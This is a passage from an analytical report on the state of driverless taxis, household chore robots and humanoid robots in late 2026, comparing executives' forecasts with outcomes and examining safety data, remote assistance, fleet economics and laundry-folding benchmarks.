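| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "Bring Fully Autonomous Driving to Streets by 2021" | 2021 | Unmet; BMW's cars still need a driver |
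| Ford, August 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 2021 | Unmet; Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Unmet; Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | "Up to 20,000" cars in two years, "serving a potential one million trips per day" | About 2022 | Overdue |
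| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | None in 2020; first passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
| Musk, July 2025 | Autonomous rides for "probably half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year" | 2025 | Unmet; one city, Austin, with an employee in the car |

Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late. That count is fair to the individual companies but a bit harsh on driverless taxis in general, because Waymo had met Ford's forecast by 2020 in every respect except "high-volume".

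Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was mostly a claim about software, because he was counting cars that customers already owned and that an update was supposed to turn into taxis. His 2025 claim still looks far from being met a year after its deadline. By November 2026, Tesla had cars without supervisors in seven cities, whose entire metropolitan areas hold roughly 9% of the US population.

### What a ride depends on

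The software first identifies what is around the car. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. The software then predicts what each road user might do over the next few seconds and picks a path, repeating the whole process many times a second. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signals. This makes the task easier, but staff have to map each new city and keep the map current.

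If the software can't find a safe move, the car can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. Brooks argues that a service with such helpers falls somewhat short of level 4, and wrote in January 2026 that cars are believed to need help every few miles. Staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stepped in every 2.5 to five miles in 2023, according to the New York Times.

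That figure looks far too high for Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports the state regulator's data for July to September 2026. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. The count may leave out advice that cars received while moving, so the true gap with Cruise could be smaller. Still, the recorded stops averaged about 73 an hour across California. If each took five minutes, six people could handle the average load for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars.

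Driverless taxis also need people on site to do work that a human taxi driver does as part of the job. Depot staff clean and charge the cars, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20, through an app called Honk, for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

In some states, the pace of expansion depends on permits. In California, one agency decides whether a company may run cars without drivers, and another decides whether it may charge for rides. The second agency approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, and the area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18. Texas and Florida require much less, and all seven cities where Tesla runs its taxis are in those two states.

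The price of a driverless taxi matters less if the car stays busy, because it is spread over more rides. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In September Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, an average of at most about 24 per car. A hypothetical $150,000 car that lasts for 40,000 rides, or about four and a half years at that pace, would add $3.75 to the cost of each ride.

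Driving without passengers may be the bigger problem. Waymo's California rides average 4.25 miles, but its cars drive about 8.2 miles in total for each ride. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter.

### Why the last fraction of a per cent takes years

A driving program can do well in a demonstration and still crash far too often to drive a taxi. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator built to expose dangerous situations that engineers hadn't thought of. Its developers used it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software was given the exact position of everything around it and still crashed about once every 240 miles. The paper puts the average human driver at one crash in about 540,000 miles.

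The software was 99.58% reliable per mile, while people are 99.9998% reliable. Matching people would require cutting the software's crash rate by a factor of more than 2,000, even though the two figures differ by less than half a percentage point. A team that halved the crash rate every year would need eleven years to do this.

Progress also tends to slow because the remaining problems are rarer and more varied. Suppose that ten kinds of problem each occur once every 1,000 miles, a hundred kinds once every 100,000 miles, and a thousand kinds once every 10 million miles. At first, the car has a problem about every 90 miles. Engineers can see the ten common kinds within a few thousand miles, and fixing them makes the car ten times as reliable. The next tenfold gain takes a hundred fixes and about a hundred times as much driving, and the one after that takes a thousand fixes and another hundredfold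 increase in driving.

Brooks encountered one of the rare cases while walking in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its lift gate. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked towards it to keep it away from the truck's driver, whom Brooks thinks it hadn't detected. A person would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round, probably after guidance from a remote assistant.

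Companies can simulate some rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation of known crashes won't include other rare events, such as meeting a truck with an overhanging load, unless somebody thinks to add them.

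### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car could go a long way without one. If a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is

e^(−λ*N*)

Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death. The 95% upper bound on its death rate per mile, λ, is the rate at which this result would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/*N*, or about 3/*N*.

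The US has had 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles driven since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, the upper 95% confidence limit on its death rate is 3/*N*, so it would need about 273 million miles to show that it does no worse than 1.1. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

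Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so they passed RAND's figure within days. Passing it doesn't complete the proof, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him.

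With one death, the upper bound rises from 3/*N* to 4.74/*N*. With two, it rises to 6.30/*N*, and the test requires about 572 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027 if nobody else died. The test is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if that car was stationary.

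Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The random error in a count of *k* deaths is about √*k*, so 95% confidence requires 1.96√*k* = 0.2*k*, or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it was driving over four million miles a week, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to cover the distance.

### Waymo's crash record

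Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages for the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
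| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo had three serious crashes where 58 were expected, which is very strong evidence of a reduction even though three is a small count. If its long-run average for this distance were nearly eight, the 95% upper bound for a count of three, the reduction would still be about 87%. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, presumably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

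Waymo made these calculations itself, so its choice of benchmark deserves some suspicion. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. It also raises the human injury count to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and leaves out freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow. An empty Waymo also has no occupant who could be injured in a crash.

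The last objection can't explain much of the reduction, because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that open airbags fell by just as much. The age of human drivers' cars doesn't explain much either. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The result has also held up as the fleet grew. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82% after 38 times that distance.

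On city streets without snow, Waymo's cars are almost certainly safer than the average human driver. It isn't known whether they prevent deaths at the same rate, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate result for deaths.

### A collision and a power cut

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman underneath. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after a minor crash, so the robotaxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

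Pulling over is the right response to almost any minor collision, so this was a typical long-tail failure. Cruise then made matters much worse by not telling regulators about the dragging. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash. GM had once expected $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025, but it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Better software might have prevented the injury, but the concealment probably contributed as much as the crash to Cruise's failure.

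A power cut across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights and exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but they sometimes "request a confirmation check" from a remote assistant first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. That day its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

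A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 30 assistants can each answer a request in two minutes, or 900 an hour in total. If 1,200 requests an hour come in, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after three hours a car joining it waits an hour for an answer. Waiting cars also block other cars, which then need help too. Six people might be enough for California on an average day, but a company needs enough assistants for days with unusually many requests.

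Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". Brooks points out that this amounts to removing a safety check because there weren't enough people to perform it, and asks what will happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network that assistants and roadside workers depend on may fail too. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers, but they will be busy responding to the earthquake.

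### The services in late 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo had once planned to reach 20,000 by about 2022. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts the company in 15 US cities, with 15 more next in line. Waymo usually opens service in a new city first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to everyone. In Houston, the last two stages were six months apart, according to Waymo.

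Waymo's last national figure, from February, was over 400,000 rides a week. By September, California alone had 357,000 a week. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national total would be around 680,000, though cars in the newer cities are probably less busy.

Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's but no longer negligible. Its cars had passed one million miles without a supervisor aboard by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). The increase works out to a little over 100,000 miles a week, about a fortieth of Waymo's driving. Fort Worth became Tesla's seventh city on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), and was the first new one in three months.

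A million miles of driving can't show much about Tesla's safety. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of federal crash reports, finds that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage and that people intervened remotely five times. With so few miles, the faster growth in crashes could easily be chance. The interventions matter if those people were steering, because that would be teleoperation rather than remote assistance.

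| Operator | Size | Where | Rides | Anyone from the company in the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000 vehicles (October 2026) | 15 US cities | Over 400,000 a week (February 2026) | No |
| Tesla | 1 million unsupervised miles in total (September 2026) | 7 cities in Texas and Florida | No comparable figure | No |
| Zoox (Amazon) | Small | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco (end of 2025) | Free, for approved applicants | No; the vehicle has no steering wheel |
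| Baidu's Apollo Go | 3.1 million driverless rides in a quarter (autumn 2025) | 22 cities, mostly in China | Up to 250,000 a week | No, on those rides |
| Pony.ai | 961 vehicles (November 2025) | China's four largest cities | Paid | No |

The Chinese figures are a year old and come from the companies themselves, both of which were expanding quickly. At that time Apollo Go was giving about as many driverless rides as Waymo, so an account that covers only American companies leaves out about half of the industry.

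### Brooks's doubts and the growth rate

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he had conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he refused to count it because people help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. The second objection is reasonable, but the first is much weaker if a car needs help once in 200 miles. A passenger who is alone in the car has most of what the forecasters promised.

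Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla, writing in January 2026 that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Ten months later, its taxi service operated in seven cities, though on a small scale in each.

Another 2018 prediction, that driverless taxis won't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, looks much more likely to prove correct. Waymo expanded from five cities to 15 in 2026, beating its promise to double the number, but it would have to more than triple it again in 2027 to reach 50. Opening in all 15 of the cities next in line would bring it to 30.

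Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars requires an even sharper increase in its rate of growth. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had about 1,840 cars in August 2025, which means the fleet has been doubling roughly once a year. At that rate it would have about 9,000 cars by the end of 2027. To reach 20,000 by then, it has to double every six months. The nearer target is harder still. 观点新媒体's *Waymo拟用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队扩至2万台* (2026) reports that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, twice as many as it had in October.

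Demand may not grow as fast as the fleet. California rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier, but only about 8% above the April peak. Waymo did not use freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably explains part of the weak summer. Hubbard's other possible explanations for the rise in empty miles are that the fleet has outgrown demand and that cars are preparing for new territory. Of these two, only excess supply would be a problem for Waymo, which is about to add 16,000 cars.

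Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money. Based on California's figures, remote assistance already costs little on an ordinary day, so miles driven without passengers, depots and expansion costs now look like larger obstacles to profit. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier.

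## Robots for household chores

A household robot has to handle almost everything it works on, while a driverless taxi has to avoid touching anything. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

In their first survey, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by 2021 or 2022. In their second, they expected this by 2027. By December 2026, robots were folding ordinary clothes in strangers' homes with very little help, but none was publicly known to match a shop employee's speed.

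### Folding one T-shirt

To fold laundry, a robot first has to find a shirt in the basket and work out which part of it is showing. The shirt lies differently every time, and it may be inside out or have a sleeve under a towel. Many robots learn from pictures of clothes lying flat with every feature visible, according to Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, so they are poorly prepared for clothes in a heap.

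Then the robot has to pick up a single shirt, untangle it and spread it flat. In *ALOE* (2026), a paper on training robots by trial and error, a two-armed robot folding T-shirts from a small basket fails if it grabs nothing or several layers at once, shakes the shirt repeatedly, starts folding before the shirt is flat, or has to flatten it again halfway through. People rarely make these mistakes, because their fingers can feel the difference between one layer and two.

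Folding itself goes wrong because cloth moves while the robot moves it. In the older "pick and place" method, the robot chooses a point on the cloth, a destination and a path in advance, and can't adjust if the cloth turns out heavier or stretchier than expected. Researchers score a fold by dividing the area where the two halves overlap by the total area they cover. If the halves are the same size and a share *x* of each overlaps the other, the score is

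*x* / (2 − *x*)

A 2024 study compared methods for folding a rectangular cloth in half, which is easier than folding clothes with sleeves. Pick and place scored 0.41, meaning that only about 58% of each half overlapped. AdaFold, a program that repeatedly checks the cloth and adjusts the path during the fold, scored 0.83, or about 91% overlap.

Finally, the robot has to carry the folded shirt to the pile without letting it fall open, and notice if it does.

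Touch should help robots with nearly all household chores, but touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more fragile than cameras, as the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. In September 2025 Holson published 15 chores as a challenge and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds AI models for robots, completed 11 of them within months, without any force sensors. Cameras on the robot's wrists show how its rubber fingertips and the object bend, and the model estimates the force from that. Lacking touch was therefore a smaller obstacle than Holson had thought. Some companies still expect touch sensors to be useful. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, put touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms of its newest robot, according to the company's *Introducing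 Helix 02*.

### How the robots learn

Developers usually train a model first on a broad range of images, text and recordings of robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task. A person records the demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely, often repeating the task hundreds of times, and the model learns to produce similar movements. The folding robot in *ALOE* started from 150 demonstrations and improved through practice.

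Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, shows how the broad stage works. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model that starts from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on pictures and text, so it can recognise a shirt before it learns to move an arm. π0.7 uses camera images and an instruction to predict the next 50 movements, which take about one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction, so it can adjust two or three times a second if, for example, a sleeve slips.

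A model that imitates all demonstrations equally will copy the clumsy ones too. The developers therefore labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and at run time they ask the model for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. They tested this by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings of T-shirt and shorts folding, and on the full set. Models trained with the labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

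Being able to use poor recordings matters because there are so few good ones. Language models were trained on text that people had already put on the web for other reasons, but nobody had been recording the joint angles of robot arms. Fung reports in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 types of robot, has more than one million recordings. If each lasts 30 seconds, which is a guess, they total about 8,300 hours, or just under a year of continuous work. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read day and night at 250 words a minute.

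Video of people doing chores is much quicker to collect. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes. By September 2026, Figure's collection, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording continuously. However, a video shows how a human hand moved, and a robot hand needs different commands to get the same result.

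Figure tested whether such data helps anyway. It trained two models on the same demonstrations of tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, but trained one of them on Index first. It then tested both on robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model with Index training, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials and the other model 9%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials for Helix 2.5, which is far too many trials for the gap to be luck.

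To pass, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. If tidying succeeded at the average rate, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. It would need more than 99% per toy to finish nine rooms out of ten. Figure ran the test itself and chose the chores, which its robots had already learned in other places, so only the homes and objects were new.

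### Speed and reliability since 2022

Before 2022, robots folded three to six garments an hour. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-armed robot that folded 30 to 40 an hour, smoothing each crumpled garment and then folding it along lines a user specified. The robot succeeded 93% of the time and also worked on garments it hadn't seen before.

| Robot | What it folded | Speed | Reliability |
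|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedFolding (2022) | Single crumpled garments | 30–40 an hour | 93% |
| Figure (2025) | Towels from a mixed pile | Not given | Not given |
| DYNA-1 (by February 2026) | Napkins, for 24 hours | About 35 an hour | 99.4% |
| DYNA-1i (by February 2026) | Shirts of various sizes | About 40 an hour | Not given |
| LeHome Challenge winner (2026) | Tops, trousers and shorts, in simulation | Not given | 79.6% |
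| Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Towels in unfamiliar homes | Under 48 an hour | 56% across three chores |
| Gobano (November 2026) | White towels in an industrial laundry | 68% of a worker's output | 99.5% |

By this evidence, shirt folding has hardly become faster in four years. The robots have become more versatile and, on simple items, more reliable. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a humanoid that traced a towel's edge with its thumb, pinched the corners and put back extra towels it had picked up by mistake. Figure trained a model it had built for sorting packages on additional folding data, without changing the model's design. A year later Helix 2.5 folded four towels neatly but took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

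Published comparisons of robot and human folding speeds imply very different speeds for people. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at roughly 60% of human speed, which implies that a person folds about 60 an hour. They also put Figure's towel folding at about a fifth of human speed. If that ratio still held for Helix 2.5, a person would fold a towel in about 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. Napkins are surely not four times as hard to fold as towels, so either at least one of these comparisons uses an odd human baseline or DYNA's napkins need an unusually elaborate fold.

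Gobano's 68% is the most useful comparison because it uses a laundry worker's actual output, though it is the company's own figure and covers only one kind of towel. The gap is wider for shirts. A shop assistant who needs 30 seconds for a T-shirt folds 120 an hour, three times DYNA's rate, and a practised one is probably quicker. The 2022 survey's date of 2027 therefore looks optimistic for mixed clothing, unless a lab makes speed its top priority.

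Most of the reliability figures come from companies that chose their own garments, rooms and number of attempts. The LeHome Challenge, a competition at a robotics conference in 2026, gave 62 teams the same test. A cheap two-armed robot with three cameras had to fold long and short tops, trousers and shorts without being told which garment it had. The best system in the simulated round, built by the independent researcher Larchenko, failed about one time in five, although it beat the runner-up by 6.1 percentage points (Larchenko, *Learning to Fold*, 2026). It came second in the final on real robots, after about a week of preparation and without access to the judges' robot. A well-funded company could presumably do better on the same test, but the result is a good reason not to read the companies' 99% figures as a general success rate for folding clothes.

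The strongest evidence from homes came in December. Sunday, a start-up, placed its wheeled, two-armed robot Memo with 20 families from the waiting list of its test programme. Over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments with no extra training for each home, no hardware failures and no teleoperation for 99.8% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. When people did take control, they did so for less than three minutes on average. Assuming Memo folds 40 garments an hour, the trial took about 46 hours, and people controlled the robot for between five and six minutes of it.

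That percentage measures who was controlling the robot, not how good the folds were. Sunday had claimed in July that its robot folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). If the rate were exactly 99% per garment, about one in seven 15-garment loads would contain a failure. A failure matters much less here than it would in a driverless taxi, because the owner can refold a shirt.

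### Epoch AI's ratings

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots' progress on six household chores using a five-level scale. None of the chores reached the top two levels, which are "pilot deployment" (real use on a small scale) and "production deployment" (commercial use with proven economic value). At the lowest level, "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and at "validated in lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting.

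| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | What was missing | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on varied clothes | Memo's trial in 20 homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success on the first try | Helix 2.5 made beds in unfamiliar homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that does dishes, surfaces and storage | π0.7 followed instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens |
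| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it | π0.7 replaced the bag in a bin |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Unfamiliar plants, and no water on leaves or floor | No clear change |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Whole recipes, and learning new ones quickly | π0.7 peeled vegetables and sliced a courgette |

These ratings use a looser standard than the researcher surveys. Rivière and Denain let a laundry robot take ten times as long as a person, because the owner can be out while it works. By their definitions, folding had probably reached pilot deployment by December. The other chores are further behind. In April, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported a much higher failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, though it covers different tasks from Figure's test.

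Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new settings a bigger obstacle than speed, and the main one overall. A factory can keep its parts and lighting the same for years, but a home changes whenever a family buys a new duvet or moves the sofa. Holson warned that Physical Intelligence's impressive robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock changed, and thought that each step towards generality took about ten times as much data.

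The 2026 results weaken this worry for new homes and new objects, where Helix 2.5 and Memo both did well without extra training. There is also good evidence that skills transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small, light arms, and none of it on a larger industrial pair. π0.7 folded shirts with the larger pair and succeeded 80% of the time. It also changed its grip, approaching the cloth from straight above, whereas people controlling the small arms had tilted the gripper.

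Ai and colleagues compared this with the performance of ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The teleoperators succeeded 80.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, since people would improve with practice. But even under human control, the arms and grippers failed on about one shirt in five, which suggests that the robot's body causes many of the remaining failures.

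Household robots are weakest at transferring to new chores. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could do some short chores for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The developers then used those instructions to train a second model to give them automatically. This takes much less work than collecting hundreds of demonstrations, though someone still has to teach each chore. Business customers also still have to supply data. When the company opened its newest models to outside developers in October 2026, it built the service around uploading recordings and fine-tuning a model on them (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

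### LEGO and furniture

Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when a robot could assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, without specialised hardware. Those who named years put the 50% date at 2026, so by their forecast the task became overdue in the middle of that year. In 2025 the start-up Generalist AI showed robot arms copying small LEGO structures that a person had just built. This was an advance in precision, but assembling a boxed set with hundreds of different pieces from a booklet is much harder. A robot that placed 99.8% of bricks correctly would complete a 500-piece set without an error only about 37% of the time, and a misplaced brick may not be noticeable until twenty pages later. Few companies have any commercial reason to attempt the task, which may explain part of the delay.

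Furniture assembly is in greater demand, and robots are no closer to doing it. In Rivière and Denain's test, a robot must assemble an IKEA dressing table that it hasn't trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. They rated this task at the early research stage. In the closest demonstration, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in position while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had specially made handles.

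Robots can fit parts together well when the parts never change. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for robots that plug connectors into battery packs. To assemble a flat-pack table, a robot must fit unfamiliar parts together, use a screwdriver and follow a plan in which an early mistake may force it to take everything apart.

### What buyers receive

The best-known home robot on sale is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and that 1X planned to bring it to American homes in late 2026. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force. But at first it can't work fully on its own, so 1X's staff take over and may see inside the customer's home through the robot's cameras. In late October,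 Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

There are no public figures for the share of NEO's work that people do remotely, and no reliable ones for how many robots 1X has delivered. The subscription price gives some idea of how far 1X needs to reduce teleoperation. If an operator costs $15 an hour, the $499 monthly fee pays for about 33 hours, or roughly an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot.

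Other companies are selling or testing something narrower. Weave's laundry robot, the Isaac 1 (Morgan, 2026, *Forget the LG CLOiD*), costs less than half as much as NEO. One San Francisco company offers cleaning by humanoid robots as a service, so customers don't have to buy a machine that may soon be obsolete (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). In Wuhan, Hubei Giga World Robot planned to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households for free from the third quarter of 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*).

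Rivière and Denain think a robot that could both fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. Memo may fold laundry that reliably, but no robot has come close to that reliability in cleaning a whole kitchen. Fung pointed out in September that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry job, which also includes carrying the basket to the machine, sorting the clothes by programme, hanging them up to dry and ironing them. Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, but cut that to at least six after Physical Intelligence's results.

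## Humanoid robots for general work

Factories and warehouses should suit robots better than homes do, because they change much less. Several companies have promised to fill them with humanoids, robots of roughly human shape that can do many jobs in places built for people. They forecast thousands of working robots for 2024 to 2026, and Tesla forecast tens of thousands. Makers have since shipped thousands of humanoids, but most of them don't seem to do paid work. Humanoids have done much better at running, and in April 2026 one finished a half-marathon faster than any person ever has.

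### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk announced a Tesla humanoid robot in 2021, alongside a person in a skintight suit. He later gave investors, staff and the public the targets below. They are taken from reports by Morris (2024), NBC Miami, Electrek (2025), Fortune (2025) and Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

| When Musk spoke | Target | Outcome |
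|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | A few simple factory tasks; no deliveries |
| June 2024 | "over 1,000, or a few thousand" working at Tesla in 2025 | Unmet |
| July 2024 | "genuinely useful" robots inside Tesla in 2025, "hopefully" high production for others in 2026 | First part unmet; second part out of reach |
| January 2025 | "several thousand" built and doing useful things by the end of 2025 | Unmet |
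| March 2025 | Ten "legions", or 50,000 robots, in 2026 | Almost certainly unmet; Tesla gives no output figure |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In January 2026, Musk conceded that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*. On Tesla's results call, he described the robot as "still in the R&D phase". heise online's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive* reported little progress since mid-2024, when Tesla showed an Optimus sorting battery cells into a box.

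Tesla now makes its Optimus robot on a production line. In October 2026 it announced the first production-quality units from its factory in Fremont, California, but its quarterly report gave no output, orders or revenue for them, as 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The line is planned to make a million robots a year, a rate Musk expects to take at least another year to reach. The first deliveries outside the company, forecast in April 2024 to be at most 20 months away, were still forecast to be about 14 months away two and a half years later.

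### Built, sold and working

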